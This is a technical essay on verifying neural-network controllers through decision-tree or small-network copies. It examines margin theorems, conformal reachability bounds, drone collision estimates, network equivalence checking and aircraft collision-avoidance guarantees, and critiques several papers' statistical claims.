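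Suppose the original is the spike network, which outputs 0.5 between 0.900 and 0.901 and -1.2x elsewhere, and the engineer can only run it. The copy is u = -1.2x, so the two runs are identical from every start outside the spike. The 58th smallest of 60 differences is 0 unless at least three of the 60 starts land in the spike, which has a probability of about 4 in a million. When that difference is 0, the widened set after one step is [-0.3, 0.3], although the network moves the state from 0.9 to 1.85. The claimed probability that the widened set contains every state the network can reach is at least 95%, but the true probability is below 0.0005%.

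The weaker claim does hold in this example, since a random start avoids the spike with a probability of 99.95%. *Scalable Data-Driven Reachability Analysis and Control via Koopman Operators* (2026) likewise guarantees that, with a chosen probability, its sets contain the system's run for one new reference trajectory from the same distribution.

Even for a random start, 95% is an average over all the sets of 60 runs that an engineer might draw. The bound from any one set may cover a higher or lower share of starts. If no two differences are equal, about 42% of sets give a bound that covers less than 95% of starts, and about 5% give one that covers less than 90%. The pendulum has 64 regions, so about 27 of its bounds probably cover less than 95%.

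*Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (2026) uses a second confidence level for this reason, and its algorithm requires a minimum number of runs. With 60 runs, an engineer who wants to be 95% confident of covering at least 95% of starts must use the largest difference instead of the 58th smallest. The paper also treats a change of controller as a separate case, because a different controller produces different runs, so an engineer who retrains the image network needs new runs.

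*Bridging Dimensions* also applies its percentages to the wrong groups of starts:

- **Single cells.** The 95% applies to a region, but the verdicts are for cells. In the pendulum task, a region is a square with sides of 0.25 and contains 625 cells. The uncovered 5% of starts could fill 31 of them completely, so the guarantee for the region gives no percentage for any one cell.
- **Verified cells.** Geng and colleagues write that α = 0.05 sets a minimum precision of 95%. But the 5% is a share of all starts. If a method verifies 10% of a region and all the uncovered starts lie there, as many as half of the verified starts could be unsafe.
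- **The whole starting set.** They also claim a 95% probability that every cell they call safe is safe, on the grounds that the regions are independent. Independence makes this worse. If each of 64 bounds holds for a random start with probability 95%, all 64 hold together with a probability of about 4%. Getting back to 95% takes at least 1,248 runs per region.

The measured precision is well above 95% in every case, much better than the proof guarantees, but it is below 100% in most. On the mountain car, about 2% of the cells that the method with several copies labeled safe contained a failing run.

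*Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) gives a more careful safety bound, which accounts separately for the random start, the errors in the predicted runs, and the limited number of samples.

### The cost of covering every start

Could an engineer cover every start by drawing more samples? Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, studied how many random runs it takes to recover a whole reachable set to within a distance r. They first exclude starting sets with thin spikes or cusps and require every part of the set to have a reasonable chance of being sampled, because otherwise no number of samples is enough. Under these conditions, they prove that any method fails on some system with a probability above δ if it has fewer than

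e^(nLT) × (R/r)ⁿ / 2ⁿ⁺¹ × ln(1/(2δ))

samples. Here n is the number of state variables, T is the length of time, L limits how fast nearby states separate, and R is the radius of a ball with the same volume as the starting set. With LT = 1, R/r = 10 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 210 samples for two state variables, 39,000 for four and 7 million for six. Their own sampling method needs a number of samples that grows at the same exponential rate, so the dependence on n and T is unavoidable in the worst case.

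The bound applies to independent random samples. In experiments with a simulated robot arm, Liu and colleagues also chose starting points adaptively to find the edges of the reachable set. This reduced the number of samples needed, but the problem still became harder as the dimension grew. Their theorem is about estimating a reachable set without a verified copy. A copy would help if the engineer knew how quickly its difference from the network could change between samples, which nobody knows for an image network.

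### Which states the action gap compares

The margin theorem needs the difference between two controllers' actions at the same state. Geng and colleagues instead define their action gap at each time as the image controller's action in the state it has reached minus the copy's action in the state the copy has reached. After the first step, these states usually differ.

The proof can still work because of how it defines the widened reachable set. At each time, it takes the range of all actions the copy can output, widens that range by the gap, and combines every state in the current set with every action in the widened range. The image controller's action is within the gap of the copy's action at the same time, so it lies in the widened range. If the image controller's current state is in the set, its next state is therefore in the next set. The induction holds for any run whose action gap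 is within the bound.

However, this calculation ignores feedback. In the running example with the copy u = -x, it combines x = 1 with an action of +1.2, which neither controller would choose there, so the first widened set is already [-2.7, 2.7]. Geng and colleagues describe a tighter calculation for their program. POLAR represents the copy's output as a polynomial in the state plus an error interval, and they widen only that interval. This keeps the connection between state and action, but it needs the gap between the two controllers at the same state.

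Combining the tighter calculation with the original definition of the gap can give a false bound. Suppose the network always outputs 0.1 and the copy is u = -x. Starting from 0, the copy keeps the state at 0 and always outputs 0, so the gap by that definition is 0.1 at every step. The tighter calculation then gives a bound of 0.2 on the state's distance from 0, but the network moves the state to 0.1, 0.25, 0.475, 0.8125 and then 1.319, which is outside the safe set.

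The pseudocode in the paper's appendix avoids this error by comparing both controllers at the states the image controller visits. At 0.8125, the copy would output -0.8125, so the gap is 0.9125 and the check correctly fails. The main text is less clear because it describes the states as coming from "low-dimensional trajectories". If these are the copy's trajectories, the gap in this example is again 0.1 and neither calculation is valid in general. The table lists the combinations.

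| Where the engineer measures the action gap | Every state with every action in the widened range | Copy's action at each state, plus or minus the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Each controller at its own state | Valid | Not valid |
| Both at the image controller's states | Valid if the range includes the copy's actions on the widened set | Valid |
| Both at the copy's states | Not valid | Not valid |

"Valid" here means valid for a run whose gap is within the bound, so the 95% still applies to a random start. If Geng and colleagues' program follows the pseudocode, the problem with the definition doesn't affect their results for widening by actions. Widening by states doesn't have this problem, because it compares the runs themselves.

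### Copying the camera instead of the controller

Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, keep the image controller and replace the camera with a network trained to generate the image from the state. A verifier can then follow sets of states through the generated images, the original controller and the dynamics. For about 92% of the starting set on a cart and pole, the verifier determined within the time budget whether the property holds. The proofs cover the loop with the generated images.

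The gap is now between the controller's action on a generated image and its action on the real image of the same state. Both actions are functions of the state, so the margin theorem applies if a bound holds at every relevant state. But training only reduces the average difference over sampled states, and there is still no formula for the real camera. This approach avoids simplifying the controller, but the largest gap must still be estimated from samples.

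### The transfer claim for the drones

In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, the copies are decision trees rather than small networks, and the actions are discrete. Farooq and Iqbal claim that the trees' safety properties transfer to the original networks. One of these properties is a 0.3% collision probability for five drones that exchange messages. They computed it with PRISM, a program that finds exact probabilities in models with random transitions.

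At the trees' fidelity of 97.9%, the first-disagreement bound is about 4.2, which is useless because a probability cannot exceed 1. Keeping the bound under the 1% limit would require a disagreement rate of at most 0.0035% per step.

For a team, the requirement is even stricter. Each of the five drones has its own tree, and the tree-controlled team can diverge from the network-controlled team as soon as any drone's tree disagrees with its network. If 2.1% is the rate for one drone, the bound for the team is 0.003 + 200 × 5 × 0.021, or about 21. The rate for each drone would have to be at most 0.0007%. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 430,000 independent states with no disagreements, and the validation set has 20,000.

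Farooq and Iqbal report that only 7% of the disagreements happen within two cells of another drone, which may explain why the collision probabilities were so similar. This doesn't make the bound useful, because a harmless disagreement can still lead to a later state where the next one is dangerous. Even if only the 7% counted, they would add 200 × 0.021 × 0.07, or 0.29, to the bound for a single drone.

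### The estimated parts of the drone model

The 0.3% is itself a probability in a model with estimated parts. The first is the random moves that sometimes replace the tree's action. How often they occur at a leaf depends on the leaf purity, the share of held-out samples there on which the network chose the tree's action. This brings some of the network's behaviour into the model, but it has several weaknesses:

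- A tree has about 1,800 leaves, so 20,000 samples give about 11 per leaf on average. If the tree and network agree on all 11, the true rate of disagreement at that leaf could still be as high as 24% at the 95% confidence level.
- A purity of 0.94 gives each of the four other moves a probability of 1.5%. If the network's other choice is always the move towards a neighbouring drone, the correct figure for that move is 6%.
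- The model draws its random moves independently at each step, while real disagreements cluster. Farooq and Iqbal found 68% of them in crowded areas, where at least three other drones are within communication range.

They do not claim that this model is conservative. The collision probability hardly changed when they removed the random moves, but that test compares two versions of the tree's model and doesn't involve the network.

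The second estimated part is the behaviour of the other drones. A joint model of all five drones would be too large, so the analysis calculates a collision probability for each of the ten pairs and adds them up. The sum is an upper limit on the probability of any collision if the pair probabilities are right. To calculate those, the analysis replaces the surrounding drones with random processes estimated from 1,000 simulated runs. Each surrounding drone's next move depends on which of 48 situations it is in, defined by its area of the grid, its number of neighbours and its distance from them.

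The simulated runs reached 44 of these situations, with a median of 87 samples each. A move a drone makes once in 1,000 times would be missing from 87 samples in 92% of cases. The collision limit depends on events rarer than that, since a limit of 1% over 200 steps allows one collision in 20,000 steps. For situations with few or no samples, Farooq and Iqbal use smoothing, which gives every unseen move a small probability that doesn't come from data.

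The neighbour model's collision probability changed by less than 0.05 percentage points with a finer or coarser grid, by less than 0.03 with added message information, and by 0.08 with half as many simulated runs. These tests show that the answer is stable when the modelling choices change, but all versions could share the same error. With three drones, a joint model was small enough to verify and gave a collision probability of 0.10%, against 0.12% from adding up the probabilities for each pair. This is good evidence for the decomposition into pairs.

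### Adding 1.68 percentage points to a 1% limit

Farooq and Iqbal also give what they call a worst case for the errors in the neighbour model. They take 0.08 percentage points as the largest error for any pair and multiply it by the 21 pairs in a team of seven drones, which gives 1.68 percentage points. They write that this leaves the total well below the 1% limit, but 1.68 points is already over it. Adding the 0.41% they computed for seven drones gives 2.09%. For five drones, the same calculation gives 0.3% + 10 × 0.08%, or 1.1%, which is also over the limit.

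The 0.08 is the change in the whole team's collision probability from halving the number of simulated runs, so it isn't an upper limit on the error of a pair either. If it came from a team of five, it already includes all ten pairs, and each pair's share would be about 0.008 points. Seven drones would then add only 0.17 points, for a total of 0.58%. That would be below the limit, but the change from halving the data only measures how sensitive the estimate is to the amount of data. It doesn't bound how far the estimate is from the true value.

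The paper proposes a better method for future work, which is to replace each estimated probability with a 99% confidence interval and use PRISM to compute the worst collision probability within these intervals. The projected intervals are 0.03 to 0.05 wide and give a collision bound of about 0.8%, still under the limit. These widths look too small for 87 samples. The standard 99% interval for a move that never occurred in 87 samples runs from 0 to 0.059, and for a move that occurred half the time it is more than 0.25 wide. With realistic intervals, the collision bound could exceed 1%.

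### What a copy adds to simulating the network

In Farooq and Iqbal's simulation, the networks had a collision rate of 0.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of ±0.09 points, so the true rate from random starts is almost certainly below about 0.3%. This establishes the claim about the networks without relying on the trees. Even 299 episodes without a collision would have shown at 95% confidence that the probability of a collision is below 1%.

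The paper presents the simulation as a check that the properties transfer, and reports that the differences between trees and networks on the safety properties are all within the 95% confidence intervals. But in its table, the differences exceed the intervals for collisions (0.1 points, ±0.09), leaving the grid (0.3, ±0.26) and keeping a minimum distance (0.6, ±0.29). The trees and networks do behave differently, although the networks did better on all six properties in the table, out of 18 that PRISM checked on the trees.

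Controllers can pass a direct test of similarity and still differ substantially. *Probabilistic Conformance for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Wang, Zarei and colleagues, 2021) presents a test for whether two closed loops satisfy a property with probabilities that differ by less than a chosen c. The paper compares neural lane-keeping controllers with the predictive controller they imitate, using the time the car takes to get close to the centre of the lane. A network with 30 neurons per layer failed at every c tried, from 0.05 to 0.40. One with 45 neurons per layer passed at 0.40 but failed at 0.25, so at some time limits its probability of being close to the centre differed from the predictive controller's by more than 25 percentage points.

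Such a test gives a transfer bound, because the network's failure probability is at most the copy's plus the allowance c. But it requires simulating the network, and the same simulations estimate the network's failure probability directly. Going through the copy adds the copy's failure probability and c to the result.

An exact calculation on the tree would be more useful for very small probabilities. Estimating a failure rate of one in a billion by simulation takes billions of runs, whereas a model checker can compute it from a model. But the result transfers to the network only if the tree's and the network's failure rates differ by less than one in a billion. For the drones, the measured difference in collision probability is 0.1 percentage points, or one in 1,000.

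Farooq and Iqbal give two other reasons for using trees. The first is that an engineer can extract and read the parts of a tree that matter for collisions, which have 8 to 15 nodes. This may help explain a failure or suggest new tests, although the tree describes the network only where the two agree. The second reason is that an engineer can verify the trees for other starting positions without distilling them again. But the leaf purities, the neighbour model and the comparison with the networks all come from uniformly random starts. If the drones start close together, all three would have to be measured again, and simulating the networks from the new starts is more direct.

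The paper acknowledges most of these limits. It states that the guarantees cover only the starting distribution used in training, that teams of more than seven or eight drones need a different decomposition, and that a grid is simpler than continuous flight. It also recommends combining the verification with monitoring during flight.

The copy helps more in the work of Geng and colleagues. They compare their approach with a method that applies conformal prediction directly to the image controller's runs, using the same data and regions but no copy. Widening the reachable sets of several copies to cover the estimated difference in states verified more of the truly safe cells than this method did, by 14 percentage points on the pendulum, 25 on the mountain car and 8 on the cart and pole. The copies' reachable sets describe the dynamics between the sampled runs, so the statistics only have to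 cover the difference between the two controllers. The benefit depends on a good copy, since a single copy on the pendulum verified 19 points less than the method without one. The guarantee still applies to a random start, and Geng and colleagues acknowledge that relying on random samples weakens the exhaustive guarantees of formal verification.

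## Checking the tree and the network for equivalence

When an engineer has the network as a formula over the state variables, there is a third option besides deploying the tree and bounding the action gap. The engineer can try to prove that the two controllers are equivalent on a region of states, which can mean three things:

- Exact equivalence: N(x) = T(x) at every state x in the region.
- Epsilon-equivalence: |N(x) - T(x)| ≤ ε at every state in the region.
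- Same-decision equivalence: both controllers choose the same discrete action at every state in the region. Papers call this top-1 equivalence, because a network chooses the action with the highest score.

With continuous actions, a tree with constant leaves can't be exactly equivalent to a ReLU network, because the tree's output jumps at its thresholds. With discrete actions, a tree and a network are equivalent as controllers if they always make the same decision. The difference between matching scores and matching decisions matters only when comparing two networks, which can make the same choices with different scores.

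### What each form gives the closed loop

Suppose I is an invariant set for the tree, and the network chooses the same action as the tree at every state in I. From the same start in I, both controllers then reach the same next state, which is also in I, so their runs are identical forever. Every property of the tree's runs from I therefore holds for the network's, including safety, the time to reach a goal, the total reward and convergence, and the tree needs no margin to allow for differences between the controllers. If I is a robust invariant set, the runs are also identical under identical disturbances, so probabilities carry over too.

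If the claim covers only some starting states, the engineer can check agreement on just the states the tree can reach from them. This is enough because the system under the network can't leave that set unless the two controllers first disagree inside it. In the running example, one discrete network matches the three-leaf tree everywhere except in [0.900, 0.901], where it outputs 1 instead of -1. The tree keeps the system in [-0.5, 0.5] from every start in that interval, and the two controllers agree there, so the network is also safe from all of these starts, despite its error in [0.900, 0.901]. This shortcut fails for epsilon-equivalence, because small differences in output can carry the system out of the tree's reachable set.

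Epsilon-equivalence on I means that the action gap is at most ε on I, so only guarantees that tolerate an action error of that size carry over from the tree to the network. For example, a tree with one leaf that outputs -x makes every state in [-1, 1] converge to 0, with a safety margin of 0.5. A network that outputs -x + 0.1 is epsilon-equivalent to it for ε = 0.1, and the safety proof carries over because 0.1 is within that margin. But the network's next state is 0.5x + 0.1, so the state settles at 0.2 and the tree's proof of convergence to 0 doesn't carry over.

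Epsilon-equivalence of scores doesn't imply same-decision equivalence either. If one network scores two actions 0.500 and 0.495 and another scores them 0.495 and 0.500, no score differs by more than 0.005, yet the networks choose opposite actions. They are guaranteed to choose the same action only where the first network's best score exceeds every other score by more than 2ε.

### Why the proof is hard in the worst case

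*Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues, 2021) proves that deciding whether two ReLU networks are epsilon-equivalent is coNP-complete. Deciding whether a violation exists is therefore NP-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem whose solutions are quick to check. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) proves that deciding same-decision equivalence is also coNP-complete.

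Both proofs start from the standard verification question for a single network f. Given linear constraints on its inputs and outputs, is there an input that satisfies all of them? The proofs turn this question into a comparison of two networks, so a fast method for the comparison would answer the original question fast too. In the 2021 proof, one network is f and the other is f with the constraints built in, arranged so that the outputs differ by at least ε exactly where the constraints hold. The 2024 construction is simple enough to give in full:

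1. The first network outputs f₁(x) + 1 and f₁(x) - 1, where f₁ is the first output of f. It always chooses action 1.
2. The second network computes how far x and f(x) are above the limit of each constraint. A few extra ReLU layers take the largest of these numbers, d. The network outputs d and -d.
3. The second network chooses action 2 exactly when d is negative, which means that all the constraints hold (strictly).
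4. The two networks therefore disagree at some state exactly when the original question has the answer yes.

The first network in this construction ignores its input and always chooses action 1, as a tree with one leaf would. Checking a network against a tree is therefore just as hard in the worst case, even when the tree has only one leaf.

### Comparing two networks jointly

The available equivalence tools compare two networks. They are useful here when the copy is a smaller network, or when an engineer has transferred the tree's proof to the original network and then prunes that network (removes some of its weights or neurons) to fit the hardware. The five-leaf tree's margin exceeds its gap to the original network by 0.22, so the proof still holds if the pruned network is epsilon-equivalent to the original for ε = 0.22.

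Both networks receive the same input. The obvious method, bounding each network's output separately and subtracting the ranges, loses that connection, but two other methods keep it.

Path enumeration, which Teuber and colleagues extended from one network to two in 2021, cuts the set of inputs into pieces:

1. Push the input set through the first network. Wherever a ReLU unit could be either on or off, cut the set in two, so that the network is linear on every final piece.
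2. Push each piece of the input set through the second network and cut it further in the same way.
3. On each remaining piece, both outputs are linear functions of the same input. A linear program finds the largest difference between them, or an input at which the highest-scoring action changes.

The number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of ReLU units. The 2021 program, NNEquiv, therefore first encloses a unit's output in a slightly larger set and splits it into more pieces only where the check fails. On nine pairs of networks, this reduced the total time from 54,390 to 1,553 seconds.

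Four of these pairs consisted of a collision-avoidance network and a retrained or smaller copy. NNEquiv proved each pair equivalent over limited input regions for ε = 0.05, taking 85 to 327 seconds. An older method that writes both networks into one mixed-integer program needed 320 seconds for one pair and hadn't finished the other three after three hours. The older method was faster on four of the five pairs of image classifiers, which have 64 inputs instead of five. In tests on 900 regions that each contained a disagreement, NNEquiv found 890 of the disagreements within two minutes each, and the best version of the older method found 315.

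The other method follows the difference between the two networks from layer to layer. Suppose a neuron in one network multiplies its input by 2 and the matching neuron in the other multiplies it by 2.01. For inputs between 0 and 10, the separate ranges are [0, 20] and [0, 20.1], so subtracting them allows a difference of up to 20.1. But the actual difference is 0.01 times the input, at most 0.1. In general, if y and y′ are the values entering a layer with weights W and W′, the difference after the weights is

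W(y - y′) + (W - W′)y′

plus the difference between the two constant terms. The first part is the old difference, scaled, and the second comes from the change in weights. A ReLU unit can't enlarge the difference, since the difference between the two outputs always lies between zero and the difference between the two inputs.

VeryDiff, the 2024 program by Teuber and colleagues, applies this to networks and their pruned versions. It computes three sets in parallel, one for each network's values and one for their difference, and halves the input region when the result is too loose. It compared well with the general verifier α,β-CROWN. The limit was two minutes per problem for the collision-avoidance networks and digit classifiers:

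| | VeryDiff | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| Collision-avoidance networks, epsilon-equivalence proved | 150 | 121 |
| Digit classifiers, epsilon-equivalence proved | 352 | 175 |
| Digit classifiers, counterexamples found | 62 | 110 |
| Particle-physics classifiers, confidence-restricted equivalence proved | 77 | 18 |

VeryDiff was typically 15 times faster on the collision-avoidance problems that both solved. This advantage shrinks as the weights of the two networks move apart. The largest networks in its benchmarks had three layers of 1,024 neurons.

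Following the difference between the two networks' scores doesn't help to prove same-decision equivalence, because even a tiny difference can reverse the order of the first network's two best scores where they are nearly tied. Teuber and colleagues therefore defined a weaker property, which requires the same decision only where the first network's confidence is at least δ. Confidence here is the best score's value after softmax, which converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. A confidence of δ implies that the best score leads every other by at least ln(δ/(1 - δ)), about 2.2 for δ = 0.9. The decision then stays the same if each score differs between the networks by less than half that lead, about 1.1.

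Checking equivalence only where the network is confident leaves out states that are important for a controller. A cart-pole network constantly switches between pushing left and right, and its confidence is low wherever it is about to switch. A closed-loop proof must cover those states too, so the restricted property is useful only if the low-confidence states are also handled safely.

Research in 2026 has moved towards comparing two runs of a single network. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) extends VeryDiff's method to global robustness, the property that similar inputs anywhere in a region give similar outputs. This property would help with measurement errors, since it limits how much a slightly wrong reading can change the action. In *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026) split the problem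 on the sign of the difference between matching neurons instead of on single neurons, and solved more of their 817 problems than with the usual splits. Neither paper compares a network with a tree.

### One query per leaf and rival action

Following differences between matching neurons can't be used here, because a tree has no neurons. It also isn't needed, because the tree's action is constant within each leaf box. Path enumeration becomes simpler too, since the leaf boxes are already the pieces to enumerate for the tree.

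For a leaf with action a and every other action b, the engineer asks a network verifier for the largest value of

(score of b) - (score of a)

over the leaf box, intersected with the region of interest. If this value is negative, the network never chooses b there. If it is negative for every b, the network always chooses a in that box. A tree with L leaves and m actions needs L(m - 1) of these queries, and each one concerns a single network. As with the gap for linear leaves, the verifier should bound the difference between the two scores as one quantity.

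The three-leaf cart-pole tree with two actions needs only three queries. Farooq and Iqbal's drone trees each have about 1,800 leaves and five moves, so each tree needs about 7,200. The size of the boxes may be a bigger obstacle than their number. These trees have a depth of 15 and 50 input features, so each path tests at most 15 features and leaves at least 35 at their full range in the leaf box. The network will probably choose more than one action in many boxes that large.

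### Listing every action the network can take

Even for small problems, the check usually fails near decision boundaries, the surfaces where a controller changes its action. A tree's boundaries run parallel to the axes, while a network's can run in any direction. Suppose a network's boundary is the diagonal of a square and a tree divides the square into 100 × 100 boxes. The diagonal passes through 100 of the 10,000 boxes, and in each one the tree disagrees with the network on one side. A finer grid shrinks the region of disagreement but never removes it. *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers* (Chang, Dahlin and colleagues, 2023) avoids the mismatch by converting the network exactly into a tree that tests weighted sums of the variables.

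When the tree and the network disagree, both actions may still be safe. An engineer can test this by replacing each leaf's single action with a list of every action that the queries couldn't rule out for that box. The engineer then verifies the closed loop again, letting the model take any listed action at any state in the box.

If every listed action leads back into I from every state in its box, the network is safe by the same induction as in the margin theorem, because the network's action is always on the list. A tree with such lists is a sound over-approximation of the network, meaning it allows every action the network can take and possibly others. If the tree's own actions are also on the lists, the proof covers both controllers.

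Suppose the network in the running example chooses among the actions -1, 0 and 1, with scores x - 0.4, 0 and -x - 0.4. It outputs 0 up to |x| = 0.4 and pushes towards the middle beyond that. The three-leaf tree switches at 1/3, so the disagreement region consists of the states with |x| between 1/3 and 0.4. The actions there differ by 1, which is more than the tree's margin of 0.5, so the margin theorem doesn't apply.

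The queries for the middle and right leaves are as follows, and those for the left leaf mirror the right one.

| Leaf box | Tree's action | Rival action | Largest lead of the rival's score | Can the network choose the rival? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -1/3 to 1/3 | 0 | -1 | -0.067 | No |
| -1/3 to 1/3 | 0 | 1 | -0.067 | No |
| 1/3 to 1 | -1 | 0 | 0.067, at x = 1/3 | Yes |
| 1/3 to 1 | -1 | 1 | -0.667 | No |

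The right leaf's list is therefore -1 and 0. Verification fails with this list because action 0 at x = 1 leads to 1.5. This is a false alarm, since the network outputs -1 at x = 1. The engineer can confirm this by evaluating the network at that state, and can fix it by halving the box and repeating the queries for both halves. Above 2/3, the score of action 0 is at least 0.267 below that of -1, so the upper half's list contains only -1.

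| Piece | Listed actions | Next states |
|---|---|---|
| -1/3 to 1/3 | 0 | -0.5 to 0.5 |
| 1/3 to 2/3 | -1 | -0.5 to 0 |
| 1/3 to 2/3 | 0 | 0.5 to 1 |
| 2/3 to 1 | -1 | 0 to 0.5 |

All next states lie in [-1, 1], so the network is safe for all time. The proof also covers any other network that chooses from these lists, such as one that switches at 0.5. After retraining, the engineer only has to repeat the queries.

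If the network switched at 0.7, the verifier would again find a violation, and splitting the boxes further would not remove it. Every box that contains 0.7 has to list action 0, which leads from there to 1.05. Running the network from 0.7 would confirm the violation. The verifier would also detect the interval at 0.9 from the earlier discrete network, however narrow it is, because any box that overlaps it has to list action 1.

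The lists make the model more pessimistic because it can take the worse action at every state in a box, even where the network always takes the better one. In a calculation over several steps, the verifier must also compute the next states separately for each listed action, so the number of pieces grows faster. Smaller boxes reduce the pessimism but require more queries. In a box with three or more listed actions, an action may be listed only because it beats the tree's action, even though a third action beats it everywhere in the box. A query comparing it with the third action would remove it.

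### A collision-avoidance policy with several actions per cell

Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, built such a policy for an aircraft collision-avoidance system without distilling a tree. Julian and colleagues had found that networks performed better than decision trees on this problem and took much less storage, which was a reason to keep the network.

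The system tells a pilot to climb or descend. It uses a separate network for each previous instruction, and each network selects one of nine options. Each network has five hidden layers of 25 neurons and four inputs: the other aircraft's relative altitude, both aircraft's vertical speeds, and the time until they are within 500 feet of each other horizontally. A near mid-air collision occurs if they are also within 100 feet vertically at that time.

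Katz and colleagues start with one cell that covers all states. For each cell, a network verifier determines which instructions the network can give. If there is more than one, they split the cell at its midpoint and repeat, down to a minimum size. The resulting tree has small leaves along the network's decision boundaries and large ones elsewhere. To save time, they first evaluate the network at each cell's corners. If it gives different instructions at two corners, they split the cell without calling the verifier. They also use the corner results to choose which variables to split on. This method took about 11 minutes for the whole system, compared with 42 minutes when every split halved all four variables and an estimated 4.4 hours for a uniform grid.

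Because the aircraft's response is random in their model, they compute a probability of collision instead of a yes or no. For each cell, they take the worst instruction on its list. Each random outcome can lead to several cells, and they assign its whole probability to the worst of them. This gives an upper bound on the collision probability for every state in the cell.

In a simplified version with the other aircraft descending at 90 feet per second, the first bound was 1, which is no guarantee. Most of the error came from large cells, which can lead to many next cells. Assuming the worst of these at every step adds error that accumulates over 40 steps. Splitting the cells where the next cells' probabilities varied most lowered the bound to 0.0305. Then splitting cells where the choice among the listed instructions mattered lowered it only to 0.0268. So the lists contributed little to the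 error here, probably because the cells along the decision boundaries were already small.

For the full system, the probability of a near mid-air collision is at most 0.0605 in any encounter that starts 40 seconds before the aircraft lose horizontal separation. In the worst case, both aircraft are descending fast and the other one is about 660 feet below. In level flight the bound is 0.0473. The calculation took about 10 days on nine processor cores.

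A real 6% risk would be unacceptable, but this figure comes from a deliberately harsh model in which the aircraft always responds one second late and, after any instruction to climb or descend, accelerates the wrong way 20% of the time. The bound covers every starting state in the range, including rare ones, whereas simulations of typical encounters average over starting states. In the cases that Katz and colleagues plotted, the bound was close to the estimates from 1,000 simulations. These results depend on the assumed probabilities of the aircraft's responses, which no verifier can check.

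The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of inputs in the worst case. Katz and colleagues consider the method suitable for controllers with a few state variables but not for those that take images as input.

### Checking whole runs for closeness

Equivalence checks compare the two controllers' actions at the same state. *Validation of Neural Network Controllers for Uncertain Systems Through Keep-Close Approach* (Zenati, Aouf and colleagues, 2023) compares whole runs. It bounds how far the output of the network's closed loop can deviate from that of a reference closed loop whose controller engineers already trust. The bound covers differences between the controllers and, within stated limits, differences between the network's system and the reference model, such as delays or unmodelled dynamics.

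Let x be the network's state and z the reference's state at the same time, and let T be the reference controller. Zenati and colleagues split the difference between the two actions in two:

N(x) - T(z) = [N(x) - N(z)] + [N(z) - T(z)]

The first bracket is the change in the network's action between the two runs' states, which the network's slope limits. The second is the action gap at the reference's state. The engineer therefore needs to bound the gap only on the states that the reference reaches, provided that they also have bounds on the network's slope between the two runs.

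In the running example, the distance between two runs shrinks by 70% per step under the network N(x) = -1.2x. If the five-leaf tree's run starts in [-0.3, 0.3], the bound therefore depends only on the gap of 0.36 on that interval, not the 0.48 on all of [-1, 1]. The tree's run and the network's run are never more than 0.36/0.7, or about 0.51, apart, so the network's state stays within 0.82 of 0.

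Zenati and colleagues demonstrated their method on a robot arm and a simulated Apollo lander. They measure closeness relative to the total size of both outputs over the whole run. One bound limits the accumulated error and the other limits the peak error, which is the one that matters for safety. Both bounds assume that the outputs decay to 0 over time. The five-leaf tree keeps the state moving around 0 forever from almost every start, so the total size of its output is infinite and the peak bound gives no guarantee over unlimited time. A tree with a linear function at the leaf that contains the goal would suit this method better, because its state can settle.

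## Choosing an option, or verifying the network directly

Computing the action gap and listing the actions the network can choose in each leaf box both require a network verifier. An engineer who has one could skip the tree and verify the network's closed loop directly. The margin theorem's two conditions together imply that f(x, N(x)) is in I for every x in I, so I is by definition an invariant set for the network. So whenever the margin test succeeds, a sufficiently precise verifier would also succeed in checking the network directly on I.

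The direct check can also succeed where the margin test fails, as with the three-leaf tree and N(x) = -1.2x. Checking this network directly takes one line because its next state is 0.3x, which lies in [-1, 1].

### Errors that build up from step to step

One reply is that a query on a leaf box concerns a single step, while a closed-loop analysis carries its approximation errors from each step into the next, where they can grow quickly. Suppose a tool bounds the network and the dynamics separately in the running example. From [-1, 1], the network's output lies in [-1.2, 1.2] and 1.5x lies in [-1.5, 1.5], so the tool puts the next state in [-2.7, 2.7] instead of [-0.3, 0.3]. Each further step multiplies the bound by 2.7. After five steps the bound is about 143, while the true state is within 0.0025 of 0. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) describes such rapidly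 compounding errors in early closed-loop tools.

Newer tools keep track of how the action depends on the state, but some error remains at every step. ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, measured the effect on a simulated aircraft taxiing on a runway. They divided the states into 16,384 cells and computed the share from which the analysis guarantees that the aircraft stays on the runway. The share was 90% with one control action per second, 76% with ten and 0% with a hundred. Faster control normally works better, but it adds more steps to each second of the analysis.

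This is a good argument against following the network's reachable set for hundreds of steps, but not against the one-step check on I, where nothing accumulates. Accumulation can also affect the tree's own proof, as it did for the cart-pole trees whose verifier ran out of memory before step 200.

### Proofs for unlimited time

A network verifier can check conditions that guarantee safety for all time, as an invariant set found with the tree does. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how to give the verifier the dynamics, the network and a Lyapunov function V as a single expression. The verifier then checks that V decreases at every step over a whole box of states, splitting the box where necessary and handling tens of thousands of pieces at once on a graphics processor. It can check whether a given set is invariant for the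 network with the same kind of query.

A tree can help supply the candidate set or function that the verifier still needs. In the running example, the reachable set under the three-leaf tree settles at [-0.5, 0.5]. The network maps that interval into [-0.15, 0.15], so the interval is also invariant for the network, and the engineer no longer needs the tree.

Li and colleagues describe training a candidate certificate function together with the controller. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study on drug delivery, also splits verification into a manageable query about the network and a separate formal proof.

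### One tree proof for several networks

The last reply is that a tree's proof survives retraining of the network. Take all networks of the form N(x) = -kx. The five-leaf tree's margin of 0.7 covers every k from about 0.83 to 1.9, so a single proof about the tree serves all of them. (The networks that are actually safe have k between 0.5 and 2.5.)

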